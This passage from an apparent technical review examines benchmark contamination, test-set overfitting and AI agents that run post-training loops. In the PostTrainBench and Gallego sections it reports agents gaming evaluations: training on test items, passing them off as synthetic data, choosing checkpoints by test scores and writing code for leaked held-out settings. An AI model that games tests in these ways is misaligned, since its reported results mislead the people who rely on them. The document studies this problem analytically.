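*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) shows how strongly this measure depends on format. A model generated both questions with answers and rewritten documents from two collections, one for general reading comprehension and one of medical records. Gradient similarity was at least 0.94 between questions from different collections, but at most 0.26 between questions and documents made from the same collection.

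This may explain why gradients catch template data that embeddings miss, since a new story in an old format still changes the weights in a similar way. It is also a likely source of error. If medical questions and reading questions can reach 0.94, a gradient-based detector may flag legitimate training data that only shares a question-and-answer format with the test. Thankaraj and colleagues call the detection imperfect.

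A higher benchmark score isn't evidence that the training data imitated the benchmark. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) split text generated by a Qwen model into two groups, according to whether each sample's embedding similarity to its closest GSM8K item was above or below 0.35. Models trained on the two groups improved on GSM8K by nearly the same amount. Since 0.35 is a low similarity, even the upper group probably contained little that imitated GSM8K, and the gains must have come from something else.

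Thankaraj and colleagues then audited 46 open-weight models and found patterns similar to those in their experiments. An audit of finished models is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because nobody can retrain each model without its synthetic data to see what changes.

### New kinds of constraint

Instruction-following tests can also be imitated if they use a short list of checkable constraints. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, and a program can attach them to any number of new requests. A student model trained on those requests may become very good at avoiding commas and adding postscripts without getting better at following unfamiliar instructions.

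IFBench, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, tests whether models generalise to unfamiliar constraints, using 58 new types that a program can check. Its developers found that most models overfit strongly to the small set of constraints in existing benchmarks and didn't generalise well to new ones. But they chose the new constraints to be challenging, so a lower score on IFBench than on IFEval reflects both overfitting and greater difficulty.

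They also wrote 29 more types of constraint for training, separate from the 58 in the test, and used the checking programs to give rewards in reinforcement learning. Training on a wider range of constraints also improved results on unseen types, so the model had not just memorised how to satisfy each training type.

The AutoIF experiments suggest the same problem, since using GPT-4 as the teacher improved scores on IFEval but not on FollowBench's more open-ended constraints.

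### Small changes to coding tasks

MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo introduced in 2026, tests coding agents for the same weakness. It takes 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changes the requirements or the starting code. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames. The reference solutions and tests are updated to match, so an agent that adapts can still get full marks.

DeepSWE should be hard to contaminate by accident. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, its 113 tasks were written from scratch and never added to the public software projects they are about. Qin and colleagues ran two agents on both versions of the 89 tasks.

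| Agent | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Each agent attempted each original task four times and each modified task twice. Having fewer attempts makes the second column less precise but doesn't bias it, because both columns give the average success rate per attempt. The standard error of each drop is about four points, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

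Greater difficulty is a much more serious alternative explanation. Suppose each modification only adds one step, which any agent gets right 82% of the time. DeepSeek's score would fall to $0.82\times 75.8=62.2$%, and Kimi's to $0.82\times 83.8=68.7$%. Both figures are within a point of the measured scores, so the scores alone are compatible with no overfitting.

The answer has to come from the nature of the changes. A competent programmer would not forget to use lowercase filenames in nearly one task out of five, so an agent that does is probably following a habit. But it could have picked up that habit from ordinary code, where filenames follow conventions, rather than from tasks like DeepSWE's. Changes to the starting code may simply require more work.

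Unlike the Inflation Score, the 13.3- and 15.8-point drops have no baseline subtracted. A comparable model whose training predates DeepSWE could provide one. If that model dropped by 10 points, overfitting would account for perhaps 3 to 6 points of the agents' losses, but if it dropped by only 2, overfitting would account for about 11 to 14. Qin and colleagues describe no such control, so their replication confirms that the drops are real but doesn't establish how much of them benchmaxxing caused.

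### A search across many benchmarks

If benchmaxxing were common and strong, models should look more capable on the benchmarks developers care about than on the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) tested for this gap and found no statistically significant sign of it. Google DeepMind, one of the developers concerned, funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

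Their method places models and benchmarks on one scale. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two classes would be similarly hard, and chose nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from each class. Both estimates had to include one shared benchmark to keep the scales comparable, and they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

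Ho and colleagues found capabilities to be 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for benchmarks, which they equate to a sixth of a year of progress. To see whether this could be chance, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two random groups. On average, 22% of these divisions produced a difference at least as large.

This is good evidence against the view that reported scores are mostly an illusion, but it doesn't contradict the experiments on GSM8K. The test's date limit excluded GSM8K, which dates from 2021. Ho and colleagues also left out models that were heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, because such models would distort the scale. That was sensible for measuring general progress, but it removed some of the most likely cases of inflated scores. A published score is also only a rough sign of optimisation, since a developer can report a score on a benchmark without training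 towards it.

The method also can't distinguish score inflation that all models share from an easier benchmark, though it can detect inflation that differs from model to model. Suppose every developer trains on data that resemble one benchmark, and every model scores on that benchmark as if its capability were 0.5 units higher. Because the score depends only on $C_m-D_b$, the fit can lower the benchmark's difficulty by 0.5 and leave all the capabilities unchanged.

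Averages can also hide differences between benchmarks. An extra 0.12 units raises a score of 50% to 53% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but to 62% on one with a slope of 4. With only 19 benchmarks, a large distortion on one or two could also be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between the rest.

In the same study, Ho and colleagues did find uneven performance on individual benchmarks. Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and to fall short on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. That focus could involve ordinary training in a valuable skill, training on tasks that resemble the benchmark, or both. Testing the models on newly written coding tasks of matched difficulty could distinguish the two, because only ordinary training should help as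 much on those tasks as on SWE-bench Verified.

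## Keeping a test set out of model selection

A test set can stop being unseen even if the training data contains neither its items nor imitations of them. Suppose a team trains on clean data, scores 20 checkpoints on a test set and releases the best one. Because the scores depend partly on luck, the highest score tends to overstate how good that checkpoint is. Scores on any development set used to choose a model have the same bias, including those on the validation split that AlpacaFarm used for tuning.

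### The best of 20 checkpoints

A model's true accuracy $p$ is its accuracy over all the questions that the test could have contained. On a sample of $n$ questions, the score misses $p$ by a typical amount called the standard error. For 500 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{500}}\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. If $k$ equally good checkpoints have independent errors, the highest score is too high by an average of $c_k$ standard errors, where $c_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

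| Checkpoints | $c_k$ | Average excess, 500 questions | Average excess, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 points | 3.6 points |

The team with 20 checkpoints would report about 64% for a model whose true accuracy is 60%.

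Real checkpoints don't have independent errors, because they answer the same questions and usually come from the same training run. If the test happens to contain easy questions, all the scores rise together, which doesn't affect the choice. When the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, the average excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Developers can estimate $\rho$ from $d$, the share of questions that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong:

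$$\rho=1-\frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

If two checkpoints differ in this way on 48 of the 500 questions, $d$ is 0.096 and $\rho$ is 0.8. The best score among 20 checkpoints is then only 1.8 points too high on average. But it still has the ordinary standard error of 2.2 points, because the choice of questions tends to shift all 20 scores together.

The correlation also makes comparisons more precise. The difference between these two checkpoints has a standard error of $\sqrt{d/n}$, or 1.4 points, compared with 3.1 points for two models with independent errors. A 3-point lead is therefore fairly good evidence that one checkpoint is better, though it would be almost no evidence if their errors were independent.

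Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score still helps if some checkpoints really are better. If their true accuracies also vary by about 2.2 points and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring of 20 scores about 5.8 points above the average checkpoint, and half of that lead comes from higher true accuracy.

### When each choice depends on earlier scores

The discussion so far assumes that all the checkpoints existed before anyone saw a score. But developers usually look at a score, change something and look again, which can make the bias grow much faster.

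Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with pure noise. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numeric features and a label chosen by coin toss, and used half for training and half as a holdout set, their term for a test set. A simulated analyst kept only the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training half and the holdout half, then combined the strongest 500 into a classifier.

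A classifier scored over 63% at predicting coin tosses on the holdout set, with a standard error of half a point, even though no classifier can predict a coin toss more than half the time. The holdout set had been used only to confirm or reject individual numbers, but thousands of these decisions had fitted the classifier to it.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described a similar attack on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows their score on part of the test data. A participant with no knowledge of the subject submits random yes-or-no answers many times, discards every submission that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest for each question. The remaining submissions are each right slightly more often than chance on the questions scored for the leaderboard, and the vote combines these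 small advantages.

With 4,000 public questions and 400 random submissions, the vote should score about 57% on those questions, while the best single submission would score only about 52%. Both would still score 50% on new questions. The excess from picking the best of $k$ fixed candidates on $n$ questions grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for the vote.

### Revealing less about the test

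Both groups of researchers proposed remedies that limit how much an analyst can learn from each score. Dwork and colleagues' program, Thresholdout, compares a model's training score with its holdout score. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores.

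Suppose the threshold is 4 points. A model that scores 71% on the training set and 69% on the holdout set gets the answer "71%". A model that scores 80% and 69% gets an answer close to 69%. In the coin-toss experiment, this method prevented the overfitting, although the reported accuracy could be wrong by up to 4 points.

The number of questions that Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set if the analyst rarely overfits. But for 1,000 queries, an overfitting budget of ten, and errors under 5 points with 95% confidence, the published formula requires a holdout set of roughly 70 million items. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use.

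The Ladder takes a simpler approach. It reveals a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. A participant can therefore learn nothing from small ups and downs. With $k$ submissions, the error in the best score is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

so even a large number of submissions does limited damage. Halving this error bound takes about eight times as many test items, however.

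A practical version sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission's score and the previous best. For the two checkpoints that differ on 48 of 500 questions, the new checkpoint would have to lead by about 1.4 points before its developers saw its score.

Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions using the Ladder and got almost the same rankings as Kaggle. The competition had very little overfitting to begin with, so this shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary competition, but not that it prevents overfitting there. They suggest that repeated testing is often less damaging than the theory allows because someone who uses a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is already following the Ladder's rule.

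The protection is weaker if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves a bound in which the required number of test items is proportional to the number of accounts. If a company submits under ten names, the test would have to be ten times as large to give the same guarantee.

### Search by language models

A language model can now do the searching itself, by proposing a program, receiving a score and proposing another. In August 2026, Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applied the older theory to this loop. His first theorem limits how far a score can exceed the truth, whatever the search does, by counting the bits of feedback it receives. A yes-or-no answer is one bit. After $k$ bits on $N$ test items, with scores between 0 and 1, the true score of the final candidate is, with probability at least $1-\beta$, no more than

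$$\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

below the measured one. For 20 yes-or-no answers on a 500-question test, this is about 13 points at 95% confidence. It is much more than the 4-point average for 20 checkpoints because it covers the worst possible strategy. With 1,000 answers, the limit is 83 points, which is useless.

A second theorem shows that a search can produce inflation of this order without really improving the program. Suppose test items come in 12 equally common kinds, which a program can tell apart. A small test of 48 items will, by chance, contain more of some kinds than others. The search groups the kinds into six pairs and makes one comparison per pair to find which kind is more frequent in the test. The final program does better than before on the more frequent kind in each pair and worse by the same amount on the other.

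If one pair has five items of the first kind and three of the second, the program's score rises on five items and falls on three. The two kinds are equally common among all possible items, so its true score hasn't changed. Gallego proves that when the program's gains and losses are as large as the scale allows, the measured score rises by an average of at least 3 points out of 100. In simulation, it rose by 14.

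Developers who tune a data mixture could do something similar by accident. If a test contains too much geometry, they will tend to keep extra geometry data and drop other data to make room for it. The effect would be smaller because fine-tuning can't trade accuracy on one kind of question for accuracy on another as exactly as the theorem assumes.

The accompanying experiments concern programs for graphics processors, not instruction data. Three leading models repeatedly rewrote such programs to make them faster, and received results only for certain settings, such as particular input sizes. Of the 53 programs that became faster on those settings, 16 brought no real gain, or failed outright, on a setting held out until the end. Claude Opus 4.7 made one program 8.1 times as fast on the measured settings but 10% slower elsewhere. Nothing in the prompts encouraged this. Two of the 16 failures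 were harmless because the hardware left no room for improvement. Gallego ran almost every combination of task and model only once.

### Tülu 3's two suites

Developers of open models have mostly relied on the simpler rule of leaving some tests unused until the end. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used a development suite of tests for every decision about data, algorithms and settings, and didn't look at scores on a second, unseen suite while developing their models. They also searched the training data for items from both suites. Each skill except safety had at least one test in each suite.

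They designed the unseen suite separately, with prompts closer to the way people use chatbots. For instruction following, they wrote a test called IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"). It works like IFEval but has 52 different types of constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter model's scores changed between supervised fine-tuning and the final version.

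| Development test | Change | Unseen test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9 to 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 to 35.7 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 67.9 to 66.0 | AGIEval | 56.2 to 59.3 |
| MATH | 31.5 to 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 to 35.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 to 83.9 | BigCodeBench | 11.5 to 7.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8 to 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 to 24.3 |

As with IFBench, the new constraints may simply be harder, so the score changes from the later training are more informative than the gap between 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD. That training improved results on both familiar and new constraints. In mathematics, it added 12.2 points on the development test but only 3.1 on the unseen one. Lambert and colleagues attribute the smaller gain mostly to formatting. The model had learned to write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language that MATH often requires,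 and kept doing so on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with both the reasoning and the automatic scoring.

The fall in the programming score from 11.5% to 7.4% is less alarming than it looks, because it is a difference of only six problems (17 to 11) on a version of BigCodeBench that has 148. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on the same benchmark rose from 12.2% to 21.6%.

The unseen suite was most revealing about individual data choices. Lambert and colleagues retrained the model without one source of data at a time.

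| Data source | Development test, without and with the source | Unseen test, without and with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH, 23.5 and 31.5 | DeepMind Mathematics, 23.3 and 32.3 |
| Persona-driven examples | IFEval, 53.6 and 72.8 | IFEval-OOD, 18.0 and 17.6 |

The mathematics data helped equally on both tests. The persona-driven examples, written by a model, added 19 points on IFEval but none on new types of constraint. Without the unseen suite, they would have looked like the most successful choice in the mixture.

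Comparisons with other models also changed on the unseen suite. Excluding safety, which had no unseen test, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 63.2 on the development suite, ahead of the 61.8 for Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which was trained from the same base model. On the unseen suite, Llama led by 36.4 to 34.2. The 70-billion-parameter versions switched order in the same way. Overfitting to the development suite could explain this. But the benchmarks were chosen to be unseen for the Tülu 3 team, and the result could also be explained by Meta having used some of them to develop Llama, which outsiders can't check.

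### What later open recipes kept

The Allen Institute for AI, which built Tülu 3, used the same division for its OLMo 2 base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the development tests largely carried over to the held-out ones, and recommends that all developers declare which tests they kept unseen.

*Olmo 3* also held out four benchmarks for its base model, but it is less clear whether it held any out for the later stages of training. The main results table for the finished model doesn't mark any test as unseen, and it includes GPQA and AGIEval, which were unseen tests in Tülu 3, alongside MMLU and MATH. A benchmark held out in one project can easily be used for development in the next.

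The same thing may be happening to tests of unfamiliar constraints. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench from the six categories of constraint in IFEval-OOD plus a seventh, copying. Its training constraints are separate from those in the test, but the same team wrote both. They designed the training set around weaknesses such as counting, formatting and copying, which the test also covers.

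Reinforcement learning on checkable constraints raised one version of Tülu 3 from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, and from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval. The training included IFEval's own types of constraint, so only the IFBench gain shows improvement on constraints absent from training. A test by another team would be better evidence that this gain extends to the constraints users think of. The model also became worse at ordinary requests, which neither IFEval nor IFBench measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

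The finished Olmo 3.1 model, from the same institute, scored 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench. Qwen 3 32B, from another developer, scored 86.5 and 37.3. Olmo's score dropped much less, perhaps partly because the institute was familiar with the kinds of constraint in IFBench.

### Other safeguards

An unseen suite depends on developers' self-restraint. Test makers can add safeguards of their own, each with a cost.

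| Safeguard | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Outsiders can't check the questions or answers | Repeated scoring, and descriptions that give the items away |
| Newly written replica | People must write and match hundreds of questions | Tuning on the replica once it is in use |
| Test renewed over time | A constant supply of questions, and retesting of older models | Habits suited to a format that stays the same |
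| Limit on submissions | Slower feedback for everyone | Selection among the submissions allowed |

Kaggle has a public leaderboard but uses a private test set to decide the final ranking. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, the public score became badly inflated while the score on 8,000 private labels stayed near 50%. A private test set gives this protection only while participants can't see their scores on it. When a developer runs a private test on another company's model over the internet, that company receives the questions.

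Keeping test items secret isn't enough if people can work out what they are. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and several of the models' programs included code written specifically for it. When he removed the information and reran the tasks, that code disappeared. On the held-out setting, one of GPT-5.5's programs had run 2.3 times as fast as the original program, but its replacement ran at 0.68 times the original program's speed. In another task, GPT-5.5 prepared for the held-out setting without being told what it was, because the setting was a well-known standard value.

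Some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself. Such a comparison measures the total inflation from leaked items, benchmark-like data and repeated selection, but doesn't show how much each contributes. It could also easily miss the 1.8-point excess from choosing among 20 correlated checkpoints, because for a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between scores on two tests of about 1,200 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points.

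If the team scores its chosen checkpoint on 500 new questions, the average excess drops to zero, because those questions played no part in the choice. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, regularly adds problems from recent contests so that developers can test a model on problems published after its training data. But once developers have tuned on a numbered release, such as the version 3 that *Olmo 3* reports, it is an ordinary public benchmark. New releases can also differ in difficulty, which makes scores from different months hard to compare.

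Limits on submissions matter most where developers can test in private and publish only their best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Users vote on different conversations for each variant, so the errors in the variants' ratings are closer to independent than the errors in the scores of checkpoints that answer the same questions. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest-scoring one would be rated about two standard errors too high if its published rating included the votes used to choose it. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so part of any lead the top one had would have been real.

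A limit on the number of variants has to be strict to make much difference, because the excess grows slowly as variants are added. Allowing five variants instead of 27 would still leave an excess of 1.2 standard errors. Only a single submission, or new votes collected after the choice, would remove the bias completely.

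## When AI agents generate the data and choose the model

Developers can now hand the whole cycle of making data, training and testing to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs, edit files and search the web. The agent repeats five steps:

1. It reads the task and the results of earlier attempts.
2. It collects or generates training data.
3. It trains the student model.
4. It scores the student on a test.
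5. It looks at the score, and often at individual mistakes, and decides what to change.

This loop combines the risks of contamination, training data that resembles the benchmark, and choosing a model that scored well by chance. An agent can also repeat the loop many more times than a person would, so the test becomes unreliable sooner.

### What the agent must not see

The agent can see its scores on a development test, but a final test stays unseen only if the agent receives no information from it before choosing the final model.

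| What developers must withhold | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Test questions, including public copies | Train on them or on paraphrases |
| Answer key, rubrics and grading program | Generate data for whatever earns credit |
| The student's mistakes on the test | Generate practice for exactly those mistakes |
| The overall score, even as a pass or fail | Keep the data or checkpoint that got lucky |
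| Notes and leaderboards from earlier runs that contain any of these | Start from choices that the test has already influenced |

The same rule applies to the people who run the agent. If they restart it after a poor final score, the final test becomes a development test.

### PostTrainBench and its "held-out" test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can do this work alone. An agent gets a small base model, one benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one GPU, but no starter code or data. Pairing four base models with seven benchmarks gives 28 tasks.

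In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' own instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the base and official models are close together. As a result, it rises in step with the mean share of the gap that an agent closes, which for Opus was

$$\frac{23.2-7.5}{51.1-7.5}\approx 36\%$$

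| Benchmark | Base models | Opus 4.6 | Official models | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling other programs) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| HealthBench, easy version | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
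| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

BFCL and GPQA account for 60% of the total gain, and much of that probably comes from learning the answer format. The students' 25.5% on GPQA is about what guessing would give, so they may have learned only to answer in the expected format. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models averaged 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching format and basic instruction-following could raise an agent's score to around 30%.

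Agents beat the official models on a few tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own version scored 67%, but the agent trained its model only for that benchmark and Google's is a general assistant. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, which republishes the leaderboard, describes the average as a measure of broad post-training competence. However, each average combines 28 models that the agent trained for one benchmark each, so it doesn't show that an agent can produce one model that is good at all seven.

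Rank and colleagues call the final test set "held-out", but it is held out only from the training data. Their instructions tell the agent that it can query the benchmark through an evaluation script. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), who reran parts of the benchmark for *BAITBENCH*, describe this script as scoring the model on the test set. In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 tested a student model on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the student scored 28.7%. Claude trained it again, got 37.3% and submitted that version. The rules for detecting contamination also allow agents to look at test questions as long as they don't train on them.

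The test therefore served as a development set, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. The problem is worst on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. Even with this bias in their favour, the agents finished 28 points behind the official models. However, those models' developers may have consulted the same public tests.

### Contamination by the agents

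A judge model read each run's code to look for forbidden training data. Among the agents that Rank and colleagues added in a later round, it raised 23 contamination flags, spread over five agents. The cases were of four kinds:

- training directly on test items;
- presenting test items as new synthetic examples;
- generating data around the student's test mistakes or the grading criteria;
- using a public dataset that already contained problems derived from the test.

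The first two are plain violations. The third follows naturally when the agent can see its student's test results, and an agent could commit the fourth by accident.

Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs, eight of them for HumanEval. If each flag belongs to a different run, the judge flagged eight of Opus 4.6's 12 attempts at that benchmark. A flagged run gets the base model's score, so the leaderboard average reflects both an agent's skill and how well it followed the rules.

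Rank and colleagues suspect that more capable agents are better at finding ways to break the rules. This is hard to establish with so few agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clear exception, since it came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

### A3 and its self-made test cases

An agent that can generate its own benchmark doesn't need a public one. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that starts from a single example of unsafe behaviour and tries to train that behaviour out of a model.

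For sycophancy, the example might be a conversation in which a user rejects a correct answer and the model gives in. Zhang and colleagues have a data-generation agent hypothesize what caused the failure, then propose related hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. For each hypothesis, Bloom, Anthropic's tool for generating behavioural tests, writes 20 queries that should trigger the failure. The agent turns these into 20 harmless counterparts, such as conversations in which the user is right to object. Without them, the student could learn to reject every correction.

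Before each new hypothesis, the agent reads the earlier queries and how often the student failed on them. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses each produce roughly 2,000 to 2,400 queries for each type of failure.

The system then divides the queries into three sets:

| Set | Share | Where its queries come from |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | Most of the hypotheses |
| Validation | 20% | The same hypotheses as the training set |
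| Out-of-distribution | 10% | Separate hypotheses, such as the most complicated ones |

A second agent fine-tunes the student 30 times. After each attempt, it adjusts the learning rate, the weight of each hypothesis and the share of ordinary instruction data. Zhang and colleagues chose the attempts with the best validation results and reported their results on the third set. For sycophancy, the student (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) failed on 5.3% of the harmful queries in that set and was wrongly defensive on 1.1% of the harmless ones.

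Setting aside whole hypotheses is much better than a random split, which would put near-duplicates on both sides. But the same system wrote all three sets, and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. The sets were also separated late, so the data-generation agent had access to every earlier hypothesis while writing new ones. A case that ended up in the third set could therefore have shaped the training data.

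Tests written by other people are therefore more convincing, and A3 did well on two of them. Sycophancy on an existing benchmark fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, and the score on a benchmark of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The sycophancy figures aren't directly comparable with the 5.3%, but a student that still fails so often on someone else's questions has learned less than the 5.3% suggests. Zhang and colleagues report no external result for their third target, jailbreaks that nest several tricks in one request.

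The system did less for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which easily lost its existing abilities. With the manually tuned settings that suited Qwen, its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this by making 85% of the training mix ordinary instruction data, which left little of the mix for the correction. Sycophantic failures fell by only slightly more than two points. One bad example can be enough for A3 to start a useful repair, but how much the repair helps depends heavily on the model.

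### Ten failures with one benchmark withheld for each

In August 2026 a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), gave agents control of the training method as well as the data. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten alignment failures in small open models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could see one another's results, and each team had up to 48 hours. Most teams tried 150 to 220 methods.

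For each failure, the agents could optimise three to five benchmarks. They knew the names of these benchmarks and saw their scores, but not the test items. If $s_0$ is the untrained model's score on a benchmark and $s$ is the trained model's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

The leaderboard used the geometric mean of these shares, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 42% but a geometric mean of 26%. If a method fails to improve results on even one benchmark, its score is zero.

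One further benchmark for each failure was withheld.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Withheld benchmark | Gap closed on optimised benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval (two parts), ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench (two parts) | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust (two parts) | InjecAgent | 79% |
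| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI (two scores), InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
| Deception | MASK (three parts) | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
| Social bias | Reference letters, biographies, stereotypes | Scenes with new occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on European law | 57% |
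| Reward hacking | Tests of chasing a stated reward, rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI | 96% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Three tests of confidence and abstention | SciQ | 39% |

The percentages in the last column are development scores, each the best of many attempts, so the ten withheld benchmarks are better evidence. The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these benchmarks were more similar than others to the ones the agents had optimised for. For power seeking and privacy, the agents had optimised for other parts of the same benchmark.

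Chen and colleagues protected the evaluator's copy of the withheld data by keeping it under a separate user account that the agents' processes couldn't read. But most of the withheld benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so the researchers also needed rules and a monitor to keep the agents from using public copies.

### Larger models and side effects

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose whichever of the leading methods scored highest on the withheld benchmark. This made the benchmark a validation set, as they acknowledge. They then applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the benchmark persisted. This is good evidence that the methods work on other models, but weaker evidence that they work on other questions.

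Petri's simulated conversations did not influence that choice. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

The deception results suggest that the agents gained little from the later part of their search. Petri's dishonesty score, on which lower is better, was 7.5 for the untrained model, 5.4 for a method from the middle of the leaderboard and 5.7 for the winner. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they couldn't tell whether progress had stopped or slowed.

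The repaired models were also likely worse at following precise instructions. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these falls could be noise, but a fall in all ten very probably isn't. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged performance on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval, but with about 200 IFEval prompts it could only detect falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

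At least for sycophancy, choosing how to train on data mattered more than generating it. When the agents could use only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, they closed 4.5% of the gap with freely generated data and 6.0% with public data. Adding an objective that compares the student's token probabilities with those of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each result comes from a single run.

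On the seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison shows what can be achieved when attempts are easy to repeat, but it is weak evidence about who has better ideas.

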